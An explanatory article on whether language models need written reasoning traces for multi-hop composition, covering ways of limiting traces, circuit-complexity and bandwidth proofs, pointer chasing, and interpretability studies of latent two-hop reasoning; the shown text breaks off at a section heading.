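# Chain-of-thought token limits and compositional reasoning: do language models need written steps?

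## What a reasoning trace is, what composition means, and how tokens are limited

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and writes them one at a time. A model can answer a question immediately or first write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought (CoT). Prompting models to write these steps became common after 2022, and developers now train their main models to do it by default. Traces improve results on many hard problems, but they add time and expense, and a model may not always need them. Whether it does matters most for problems that take several operations in a row, each using the result of the last.

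### Tokens, forward passes and written steps

The network produces each token with a forward pass, which is one run through all its layers. Every token of the text so far enters the first layer as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer updates these vectors, partly through attention, an operation that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The final layer scores every token the model could write next. The software picks one, usually from among the highest scores, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) describe a trace as the product of this loop, which applies the same architecture repeatedly to a growing context.

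Most models use the same number of layers for every token, however hard the question is. Some recent models are "looped", meaning that they send the vectors through the same layers more than once in a single pass, which still produces only one token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026 that runs its 22 layers twice and so behaves like a network 44 layers deep.

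Raschka illustrates a trace with a small puzzle: find two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model first tries 5 and 5, works out that the product is 25, goes back, and tries 3 and 7. He calls such steps a scratch pad that also adds computation, and the two roles are worth keeping apart. The added computation is easy to see, since a trace of 100 tokens means 100 more forward passes before the answer. (Filler tokens, such as a count from 1 to 300, add computation too, but they record no steps.)

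The scratch pad helps because information in a standard network moves up through the layers and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from a high layer back down to a low one. A result that first forms near the top therefore arrives too late for the lower layers to use. Once the model writes that result as a token, it enters the next pass at the bottom, where every layer can use it. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in models, describes written steps as a form of external memory.

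Users often cannot read this memory. OpenAI does not show developers its models' reasoning tokens, though it charges for them and reports the total with each response. It says a problem may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Researchers who study commercial models therefore often know the length of a trace but not its contents.

### Composition

Composition means solving a problem by chaining operations so that each uses the result of the one before. For example, answering "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" requires finding that Nikola Tesla died at 86 before looking up element 86, which is radon. Each operation is called a hop, so this is a two-hop question. Written as functions, the first hop is f(Tesla) = 86, the second is g(86) = radon, and the answer is g(f(Tesla)).

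With a trace, the model might write that Tesla died at 86, then that element 86 is radon, and then give its answer. Each step requires only one fact. When the model has to name the element, it has already written "86", so the remaining task is the same as if someone had asked for element 86 directly.

Without a trace, the model must write the answer immediately, so the number 86 never appears in the text. If the model uses 86 at all, it must compute it in its internal activations and then use it there to find radon, with the second lookup happening in later layers than the first lookup. Researchers call this latent reasoning. Pan and colleagues call it "implicit reasoning" and call the written kind "explicit reasoning".

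Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide for developers, gives "Where was DeepMind founded?" as an example of a request that requires no thinking. A model that has often read "DeepMind" near "London" needs only that one association. Some questions that appear to need two hops can also be answered in one. For "In which town was the author of *Hamlet* born?", so many pages mention *Hamlet* and Stratford-upon-Avon together that a model could answer without identifying Shakespeare. Pan and colleagues call this a factual shortcut. It is a simple case of pattern matching, which is answering from similarity to cases seen in training without carrying out the steps. The Tesla question is a better test because very little text connects Tesla with radon, though a model could still get a single question right by luck.

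The number of facts in a question can also differ from the number of hops. To add the age at which Tesla died to the atomic number of uranium, a model must recall two facts, but neither depends on the other, so it can look up both at the same time and then add them. In the earlier Tesla question, the model has to do the lookups in order, and that order might require written steps.

A wrong answer can also come from a missing fact. A model that has not learned Tesla's age at death will miss the question with or without a trace, so its failure is not evidence about composition. A wrong answer is evidence of a failure to compose only if the model answers each hop correctly when asked separately.

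### Ways of limiting the trace

Researchers restrict written steps to find out what they contribute. A token limit is any restriction on the length of the trace. The strictest is the no-trace condition, in which the model must answer immediately. The six common methods do not all control the same thing.

| Method | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Forbidding the trace | Whether the model writes any reasoning tokens |
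| Asking for k words | The length requested for a visible trace |
| Setting an effort level or token budget | Roughly how much the model reasons before answering |
| Cutting the trace off and forcing an answer | The exact maximum number of reasoning tokens |
| Training on shortened traces | How much the model writes after its weights have changed |
| Putting many tasks in one prompt | Reasoning tokens per task, indirectly |

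The simplest way to forbid a trace is to tell the model not to write one. In September 2026, Rohan Subramani tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, on multi-hop questions. He told them not to reason and to "Emit the final answer on your very first token." He checked the token counts that OpenAI returned, which showed zero reasoning tokens on all 540 samples from each model.

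A setting that turns reasoning off would be cleaner than an instruction, but AI companies have been removing it. GPT-5.2 accepted a reasoning effort of "none", but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request returns an error if it tries to disable thinking (the company's word for reasoning before the answer), set a token budget for it, or supply the opening words of the reply. Anthropic still lets developers turn thinking off on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5, at effort levels up to "high". Google does not allow this on Gemini 3.1 Pro. To test several of the strongest models without a trace, researchers therefore have to tell the model not to write one and check that it complied.

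Asking for a set number of words lets the model write out some reasoning. Tomlinson and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for a visible trace of exactly 50, 100 or 200 words, with its effort set to "none" so that hidden reasoning could not compensate for a short trace. In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) told models to use no more than 100 tokens and found that the models either ignored the limit or lost accuracy.

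Most developers now let users set an effort level. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though a given model may support only some of them. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as "soft guidance" that doesn't guarantee a particular token count. Numeric budgets are also approximate. Google accepts a budget between 128 and 32,768 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but warns that the model may use more or fewer tokens than the budget.

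OpenAI and Anthropic also offer a hard cap on output tokens, which covers the trace and the answer together. A model can therefore use all of these tokens on reasoning and return no answer. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) measures how often a limit interferes with the truncation rate, Pr(L > b), where L is the length a trace would reach with no limit and b is the budget. This is the share of questions on which the model runs out of tokens. With a budget of 512 tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, accuracy was 99.0% where the model finished naturally and 31.8% where the limit cut it off, although the problems with long traces were probably harder to begin with.

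A researcher who runs the model on their own computers can stop the trace at a set budget and make the model answer from what it has written so far. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), software counts the reasoning tokens. When the count reaches the budget, which ranged from 256 to 4,096 tokens in the experiments, the software sets the score of every token except the end-of-reasoning marker to minus infinity. The model can then write only that marker, after which it goes on to its answer. A simple cap instead stops all output at the limit, and the researcher has to search the fragment for an answer. This tends to underestimate what a model can do, according to *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025).

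Researchers can also cut a trace by proportion. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) let a model finish its trace, kept the first 75%, 50% or 25%, and added a sentence saying that the model now had enough information to answer. A proportional cut removes more tokens from a long trace than from a short one, whereas a fixed budget may leave the short one untouched.

Training on shortened traces changes the model itself. The method in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) starts with worked solutions and deletes a few more tokens of the working at each stage, until the model is learning to go straight from question to answer. Kalwar (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, makes two copies of one model, a teacher and a student, and trains the student to work without part or all of the trace. In *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026),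 the student reads only the beginning of a trace and learns to match the answers the teacher gives after reading all of it. Models trained this way also wrote shorter traces even without truncation. These experiments show what a network can learn to do with fewer written steps, but they are weaker evidence about what the original model could already do.

The last method puts several questions into one prompt without setting a token limit. Srivastava and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 up to 15 questions from the same dataset at once. Across 13 benchmarks, average reasoning fell from 2,950 tokens per question to 710, while accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%. They offer several explanations for the shorter traces but have not established which is right. *REST* (2025) uses the same method to stress-test 34 reasoning models with up to 12 problems at a time.

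### Three meanings of "needed"

Whether a model "needs" its trace can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement comes from running them together.

One question is whether any network of a given design, however well trained, could in principle solve the problem with no trace. Mathematics can sometimes settle this. Tomlinson and colleagues study token complexity, the smallest number of reasoning tokens needed to solve a problem of a given size reliably. They prove that, for an idealised model, this number grows at least in proportion to the size of the input on some problems. Such a result is about what happens as problems get larger, so it does not rule out answering a two-hop question immediately.

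Whether a particular model needs a trace is a separate question, and only a test can answer it. One of Subramani's questions asked for the surname of the most famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Without a trace, GPT-6 Astra was right in all 20 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. If Sol can solve it with a trace, then Sol needs one here and Astra does not, so whether the question requires a trace depends on the model.

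Often, though, a trace helps without being necessary. A model may get most questions of some type right immediately and a few more after writing out the steps. Pan and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 benchmarks by Sprague and others, in which written reasoning brought large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and small or negative ones elsewhere. The length of a trace is a poor guide to how much of it was necessary. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* reports that when only the first quarter of each trace was kept, nearly half of the solutions that had been correct stayed correct. The later steps still mattered for the rest.

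There are three competing views of composition. The first is that composition needs written steps, because one forward pass can do only a limited amount of sequential work, and a long enough chain of hops will exceed that limit. The second is that models can compose through latent reasoning, for example by finding Tesla's 86 and using it without writing it down. The third is that traces mostly reproduce patterns learned in training. If so, a model could write out both hops of the Tesla question neatly because it has seen many solutions laid out that way, and a neat trace would be little evidence that it had carried out the steps.

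## The view that composition needs written steps

The argument for written steps starts from the limited number of layers in a model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built from the attention layers described above. An operation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer, so a network with 40 layers can do at most 40 operations in sequence before it writes a token, however many hops the question has.

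Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, trace this weakness to the lack of a path from high layers back to low ones, which written tokens provide. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, similarly argue that the number of layers limits how many serial computations a model can perform without written tokens, and that writing T tokens can raise this number to T. Developers fix the number of layers when they build a model, but the number of written tokens can grow with the problem, so only a model that writes out steps can finish a long enough chain.

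### A forward pass as a circuit

To prove statements of this kind, researchers compare transformers with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a set of gates joined by wires, with no loops. Each gate takes in bits and puts out one bit, for example the AND of its inputs. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is also the number of steps that have to happen in order. Four classes of problem matter here:

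- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when the depth stays the same for inputs of every length. A gate may have any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow only as a fixed power of the input length. These circuits cannot work out parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s.
- TC0 also allows majority gates, which put out 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. With these gates a circuit can count.
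- L contains the problems that an ordinary program can solve with very little working memory, enough for a few counters but not for a copy of the input.
- P contains the problems that a program can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of the input length. This is the usual formal meaning of "efficiently solvable".

Each class contains the one before it. Mathematicians have proved that AC0 is smaller than TC0, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P. Most researchers believe that it is.

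A transformer that answers without written steps can solve only problems in a low complexity class. The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit of fixed depth and then stacks the circuits. Since the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the whole stack. The exact class depends on precision, the number of bits the network uses for each number. Li and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of bits, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC0. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, the limit is TC0.

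One problem that probably lies outside TC0 is deciding whether five cups end up in their original order after n shuffles, each following a stated rule such as "swap the first and third". A circuit can save time by merging neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 shuffles and twenty for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with n, and nobody knows how to solve the problem in a fixed number. If a fixed number were enough, TC0 would equal NC1, a class which contains TC0 and consists of the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth. Few researchers expect the two classes to be equal.

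### What a trace of each length adds

The theorems sort traces by how their length grows with the length of the input, n. The middle column below leaves out constant factors.

| Growth of the trace | Tokens when n = 1,000 | What the model can solve |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 0 | Problems in AC0 or TC0, depending on precision |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | Still only problems in AC0 or TC0 |
| Linear | About 1,000 | Everything a finite automaton can solve, including the cups |
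| Polynomial, for example n² | About 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems in P |

Logarithmic traces add so little because a circuit can test every possible trace at once. Ten binary tokens allow only 1,024 different traces, so the circuit can run a copy of the network for each one in parallel and keep the copy whose tokens match what the network would have written. This needs more gates but only a fixed amount of extra depth. With 1,000 binary tokens, the circuit would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ copies, so the method fails. Merrill and Sabharwal, who proved a looser limit for logarithmic traces (the class L), could not find any concrete reasoning problem that such a trace would help solve.

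With a linear trace, a model can imitate a finite automaton, a device with a fixed list of states that reads its input one symbol at a time and updates its state after each one. For the cups, the state is their current order, which the model writes down after every shuffle. A model with a linear trace still cannot solve problems that take much more than n² time.

For traces of polynomial length, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, at one token per step. Each token records the machine's state, what it wrote on its tape and which way it moved. The trace doesn't include the tape, so the model has to reconstruct it. The model adds up the past moves to find the machine's current position, uses attention to find the last time the machine was there, and reads off what the machine wrote. Li and colleagues do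 something similar for circuits, with each token giving the output of one gate. Attention retrieves the gate's inputs from the question or from earlier in the trace, and the rest of the layer computes the output. With T tokens, a transformer can therefore imitate a circuit of T gates, of any depth.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch to test the theory. Training on a written trace gives a model more to learn from as well as more steps to compute with. To separate these effects, they compared models that wrote out the partial results with models that were trained to predict the same partial results but could not write them down and read them back. On composing shuffles of five items, the models without a trace mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5, and only the models with a trace did well. On addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, shallow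 models handled inputs of reasonable length without a trace. These results fit the theory well, though the networks were small and each learned a single task.

### A limit on information

Besides depth, a forward pass is limited by how much information can reach the position where the model writes its next token. Tomlinson and colleagues study this limit using the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) model, an idealised language model that Schnabel and others introduced in 2025.

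The BAPO model splits a text into a prefix and a suffix and lets information from the prefix reach the suffix in two ways. The first is a summary of at most *a* bits, where *a* is the prefix bandwidth. The network has to compute this summary without knowing what the suffix contains, because attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The second is attention from the suffix back to at most *b* tokens of the prefix, where *b* is the attention bandwidth. The choice of these tokens can depend on the suffix. The model must produce the right output from the summary, the chosen tokens and the suffix, wherever the text is split.

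Parity needs only a = 1 and b = 0, because one bit can record whether the prefix has an odd number of 1s. Looking up the token at a given position needs a = 0 and b = 1. Both problems are "BAPO-easy", meaning that some fixed a and b are enough for inputs of every length. Majority, which is deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, is "BAPO-hard". If 99 bits come before the cut, recording how many of them are 1s takes seven bits, because the count can be anything from 0 to 99. Longer inputs need more bits, so no fixed number of bits is enough.

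Different problems are hard under the two theories. Majority is hard for a BAPO, but a single gate solves it in TC0. Parity is easy for a BAPO but cannot be computed in AC0. A claim that a problem "needs" a trace therefore depends on whether the theory limits depth, precision or information.

With a trace, the device writes one token at a time, and the same two limits apply to each token. The token complexity of a problem is then

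c(n) = min over devices B of (max over inputs x of the number of tokens B writes on x),

where x is any input of size n, and B is any device with fixed bandwidths that solves all of those inputs. In words, it is the trace length of the best possible strategy on its worst input.

### Why majority needs a long trace

For majority, this length grows at least in proportion to n. The proof assumes a device with a shorter trace and constructs two inputs that the device cannot distinguish. The proof is easiest to follow with a one-bit summary (a = 1).

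The first job is to make attention useless. Work out which positions in the prefix the device would attend to, and fill them with 0s and 1s that will be the same in every test input. Tomlinson and colleagues call these masking tokens. Use equal numbers of each, so that they do not affect the majority. Then fill three of the remaining positions in one of three ways: 111, 011 or 001. The summary has only two possible values and there are three prefixes, so at least two prefixes must share a summary. (This is the pigeonhole principle: three pigeons in two holes means that two share a hole.) For any two that do, there is a suffix that gives them different answers:

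| Prefixes with the same summary | Suffix | 1s and 0s with the first prefix | 1s and 0s with the second prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 and 011 | 001 | 4 and 2, a majority | 3 and 3, no majority |
| 111 and 001 | 001 | 4 and 2, a majority | 2 and 4, no majority |
| 011 and 001 | 011 | 4 and 2, a majority | 3 and 3, no majority |

The device receives the same summary, attended tokens and suffix in both cases, so it must give the same answer to both, and one answer is wrong. For a larger summary, the proof uses 2ᵃ + 1 prefixes, one more than the 2ᵃ possible summaries.

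A trace that grows more slowly than the input does not help. The model has the same information in both cases when it writes the first token, so it writes the same one. The second token is the same too, as long as masking tokens also cover the positions the model attends to at that step. Each extra token of trace requires only a fixed number of extra masking tokens, so a long enough input has room for all of them, and the two traces match.

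Tomlinson and colleagues use the same method to prove linear lower bounds for two more problems. In triplet matching, the device gets a list of numbers and must decide whether any two of them, added to the last one, make a multiple of some fixed number. In graph reachability, it gets a list of one-way links and must decide whether they connect one point to another. For graph reachability, the trace must grow at least in proportion to the number of links.

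They also look for strategies that come close to these limits. For triplet matching, the device can go through the list, write the partner each number needs, and check whether that partner appears. This takes a linear number of tokens, so the lower bound is tight. Keeping a binary count of the 1s solves majority in about n log n tokens. An ordinary graph search solves reachability in about n² tokens for n points, which matches the lower bound when most pairs of points are linked.

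These lower bounds hold even for a device that is in some ways much more powerful than any real network, because the theory puts no limit on how hard the summary is to compute. By copying out its input, the device could solve any yes-or-no problem in n + 1 tokens, including problems that no computer can solve. Tomlinson and colleagues had to weaken it to get realistic strategies. Since the bounds apply to the stronger version too, a better reasoning method cannot get around them while the two bandwidths stay fixed. A fixed token budget will therefore become too small for these problems as inputs grow, however well a developer has trained the model to be brief.

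### Pointer chasing

Counting and searching involve the whole input, but a chain of hops may involve only part of it and can need far fewer tokens. The standard example is pointer chasing. Each cell of a table holds the number of another cell, and the task is to follow these numbers for a given number of hops.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

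Cell 8 points to 6, cell 6 to 5, cell 5 to 3, and cell 3 to 2, so four hops from cell 8 give the answer 2. The trace is "6, 5, 3, 2". To write each token, the model only needs to look up the cell whose number it has just written.

Tomlinson and colleagues prove that a chain of κ hops never needs more than κ tokens, however long the input is. If the table had 8,000 cells, the trace would still be four tokens long. Without a trace, pointer chasing is BAPO-hard if the number of hops keeps growing. If the number of hops is fixed, a version of the device with κ layers can do κ hops without a trace, one per layer. By that count, a two-hop question needs two layers that can each do a lookup.

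### Smaller choices

A trace may also help a network that has enough depth and bandwidth to do without one. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering as a choice among m possible answers and estimate that the error is proportional to m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d), where D is the number of training examples and d is the number of dimensions along which the inputs really vary.

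If d = 3 and we ignore the factor with D, which stays the same throughout, a single choice among 1,000 answers has an error proportional to 1,000^(2/3), or 100. Three successive choices among ten options also cover 1,000 answers, but their errors add up to 3 × 10^(2/3), or about 14. For small problems, splitting increases the error. One choice among four answers gives 2.5, while two successive choices between two options give a total of 3.2. According to the formula, splitting stops helping once each choice has about e^(d/2) options, which is between four and five here.

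The calculation assumes that the model has as many training examples for each small choice as for the large one, which is more plausible for arithmetic steps than for obscure facts. Nadgir and colleagues also measured the uncertainty of next-token predictions by Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on grade-school arithmetic problems. The uncertainty was much lower within a written solution than when the model had to give the answer immediately. This supports the claim that written steps help, which is weaker than the claim that models need them.

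### How far the proofs reach

The main weakness of the case is that none of these theorems gives the input length at which a real model fails. They show that a network of fixed depth will fail once inputs are long enough, which could mean 20 hops or 20 million. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier work, which treated depth as constant and so left unclear what a network can do on short inputs.

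Under the theorems, a network also fails if it gets even one input of a given length wrong. A model that was right 99% of the time would fail by this standard, though most users would say it could do the task. The theorems about what traces make possible show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume a simplified form of attention and a slightly altered network. Kolaitis and Sengupta call it a central challenge to connect such results to the behaviour of trained models.

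Another difficulty is that the limit depends on numerical precision. The AC0 limit doesn't rest on any unproved conjecture, but it applies only when precision is fixed. If precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, the limit is TC0, and the claim that a transformer cannot track the cups depends on the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1. Real models usually compute with 16- or 32-bit numbers. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so at the input lengths people use, this precision could count as either fixed or logarithmic.

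The BAPO bounds depend on the bandwidths being small and fixed, which is an unproven hypothesis about real models. A seven-bit summary would be enough to solve majority for 100-bit inputs in one step, and a vector inside a large model contains thousands of numbers. The hypothesis has some support, since GPT-5.2's accuracy on all three problems fell towards chance on longer inputs when it had to answer immediately.

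### More hops than layers

Some chains of k hops take far fewer layers than the k suggested in the opening argument. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that a transformer can follow k hops through a text in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down.

Their method doubles the length of the jump at each layer. In the table above, each cell stores where one hop leads. In the next layer, all the cells simultaneously copy the pointer from the cell they point to, which gives each one the result of two hops. One layer later, each cell copies the two-hop pointer from its two-hop destination, which gives it the result of four hops.

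| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one hop | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| After two hops | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| After four hops | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Cell 8 now holds the answer, 2, and the network never followed the chain one hop at a time. When the number of hops is not a power of two, the network combines jumps, so five hops become a jump of four and a jump of one. The formula includes two extra layers because Sanford and colleagues use ordinary text instead of a numbered table. In their task, one hop means finding the last earlier place where the current letter appeared and moving to the letter after it. The network needs two layers to find where each of these hops leads.

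By this formula, a 20-layer network could follow more than 500,000 hops. Sanford and colleagues also trained networks of two to six layers on sequences of 100 letters and found that each added layer roughly doubled the number of hops a network could learn. Networks with four layers handled up to 4 hops, those with five handled up to 8, and those with six handled up to 16, the most tested. The attention patterns in the trained networks resembled the jumps in the proof.

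The BAPO model leaves this method out. Its attention can fetch only the original tokens of the prefix, so any longer jumps computed in the prefix would have to fit into the summary. In a real transformer, attention carries processed vectors, and a cell can pass on a jump it has just computed. The failure of a BAPO with a fixed number of layers at pointer chasing therefore does not show that a transformer with the same number of layers would fail.

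Networks still need some depth. Assuming a standard conjecture about parallel computing, Sanford and colleagues prove that the number of layers must grow at least logarithmically with the number of hops unless the network is very wide. They also show that a one-layer network needs at least k tokens of trace for k hops, again unless it is very wide. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can simulate any finite automaton, which covers the cups, and can decide whether a graph is connected. Under the usual conjectures, no fixed depth is enough for either task. In the paper's training experiments with automata, the depth that networks needed closely matched the theory. Developers can therefore raise the limit considerably by adding a few layers or using looped models.

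However, doubling works only if every intermediate item is in the text, so that all the lookups can happen in parallel. The hops also have to run backwards, because a token cannot attend to later tokens. The Tesla question meets neither condition. The number 86 is not in the prompt, so the network has no token at which to look up element 86 before it has worked out Tesla's age. When the facts come from the model's memory, the lookups probably have to happen one after another, so the number of layers needed would grow in proportion to the number of hops.

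## The view that models can compose without writing steps

A network might also work out an intermediate result in one layer and use it in a later one, without writing it down. Research on this possibility began with a measure of how often models fail at it. In 2022 Press, Zhang and colleagues, in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, asked GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and general knowledge, and asked about each hop separately as well. The models often got both single hops right and the combined question wrong. The compositionality gap is the rate of such failures:

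gap = (questions with both hops right but the combined answer wrong) ÷ (questions with both hops right)

Missing facts therefore cannot inflate the gap.

Newer models still have a compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it on four tasks, such as giving an author's birth year when given only the book's title. Without written reasoning, the gap was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 1 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), and 39% for the largest, which has 405 billion. The 70-billion-parameter model did as well as the largest. The gap was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini with up to 2,000 reasoning tokens and 49% for GPT-4o without written reasoning, though the two models differ in other ways too.

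A 39% gap also means that the largest Llama model correctly answered 61% of the combined questions for which it had both facts. The case for latent reasoning depends on how models get such questions right.

### A two-hop lookup, layer by layer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced what happens inside six open-weight models when they complete sentences like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first hop leads from the song to John Lennon, and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Researchers call the middle item, here Lennon, the bridge entity.

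In the early layers, the vector at the token "Imagine" comes to represent Lennon. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token, "is". In the later layers, the vector at "is" comes to represent Yoko Ono, and the model writes her name.

To see what a vector represents, Biran and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes. They copied the vector from one layer into a different prompt, which listed a few names with short descriptions and ended with "x". The copied vector replaced the one for "x", and the model continued the text. If it went on to describe John Lennon, the vector must have contained information about him.

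In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 7.7 on average and the final answer at layer 16.9. Among questions the model answered correctly, the method found the bridge entity at the end of the first hop in only 49% of cases. But the method misses a good deal, since it found the final answer at the last token for only 71% of these questions, even though the model then wrote that answer.

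Finding information in a vector doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from the song title to the last token, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the model still answered correctly. Using this test and two ways of reading the vectors, they detected information passing between the two positions in 78% to 97% of correct answers, depending on the model.

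### When the first result arrives too late

Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so a fact may be available in some layers but not others. Suppose a 40-layer network can look up the performer of *Imagine* only in layer 25 and Lennon's spouse only in layer 12. It can answer either question separately. It has enough layers for both lookups, but it can't answer the combined question in one pass, because it identifies Lennon at layer 25 and can't go back to layer 12 to look up his spouse.

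The timing of the first hop gives this explanation some support. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. Four of the six models showed such a delay, but in the other two the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

In a second experiment, Biran and colleagues tested the explanation more directly with a method called back-patching. They took a vector from a later layer, put it back at the same token in an earlier layer, and let the network continue from there. A result computed too late could then pass through the layers it had missed. This fixed between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. They counted a failure as fixed if any choice of the two layers gave the right answer, so these figures are upper limits. Using the method on a question would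 require already knowing the answer or having a way to choose the layers.

In longer chains, the answer can appear before the intermediate facts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on questions of up to four hops. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable in Llama 3 8B at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, which is the expected order. On four-hop questions that the model answered correctly, the answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later layers select among them. An answer that appears before the facts it depends on could also come from a shortcut, so the longer questions are weaker evidence of composition than the two-hop ones.

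A model may answer even a two-hop question without representing the intermediate answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined the internal vectors of a small Llama 3 model during different tasks. When the model had to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym appeared first. For "bogus", "authentic" appeared before "auténtico". When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, it often answered correctly with no sign of the director in any layer.

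The direct route was more common on tasks where roughly the same shift in vector space led from question to answer in every example. The model could then apply this shift without looking anything up in between. Whether the model took the direct route had little to do with its accuracy, so a right answer alone is poor evidence of composition.

### Removing the shortcuts

The obvious objection is that models have memorised the answers to combined questions. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, found that 85% of the questions in a set made by Press and colleagues named a person who appeared together with the answer somewhere in one public collection of training text. A model could have learned the link between that person and the answer directly.

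Yang and colleagues therefore built a set of 7,232 questions called SOCRATES. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and removed every question whose starting point and answer appeared in the same document. They also asked each model each question with the starting point left out, and excluded the question if the model still answered correctly, because it might have been guessing a common answer. Finally, they excluded any reply that stated the intermediate fact.

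They then measured how often 41 models answered the combined question correctly when they had both single facts. The two best models did very well on one kind of question and very badly on another:

| Intermediate fact | Questions in SOCRATES | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| A year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

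When the intermediate answer is a country, a typical question asks for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is. When it is a year, a typical question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. The overall figure of about 8% is weak evidence about latent reasoning in general, because the intermediate answer is a year in 96% of the questions. The result for countries is much more impressive but comes from at most 166 questions.

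With a trace, GPT-4o answered 92.8% of the combined questions correctly, and its success varied much less with the type of intermediate fact. It could therefore use the facts about years once it had written the year down. Yang and colleagues speculate that models do better with countries because training text more often presents facts about a country together or in combination. They also found that the bridge entity became readable inside Mistral 7B, a smaller model, more often when it was a country than when it was a year. The intermediate fact in the question about Tesla and radon is a number, so the question is probably one of the harder kind.

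On a similar set of questions without these controls for shortcuts, models appeared to compose about three times as often. The controls are imperfect because companies do not publish their training data, so Yang and colleagues had to search public text instead. When they rechecked the country questions with Google Search and removed every pair that appeared together on the web, the high scores remained.

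OLMo 7B was the one model whose training text could all be examined in the order the model read it. It learned to answer 13 questions although the starting point and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. For 12 of them, it learned both single facts before it began to answer the combined question. Thirteen is a small share of the 110 questions for which it had learned both facts, but the model could not have memorised these combined answers from a single passage.

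Models may need a lot of training before they can compose reliably without written steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained from scratch on up to a trillion tokens of public text. On two-hop questions about birth years, only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text. The paper also notes that latent and written reasoning can add to each other. A model that takes two hops per written step could, in principle, complete twice as many hops in a trace of the same length as a model that takes one.

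### Teaching models invented facts

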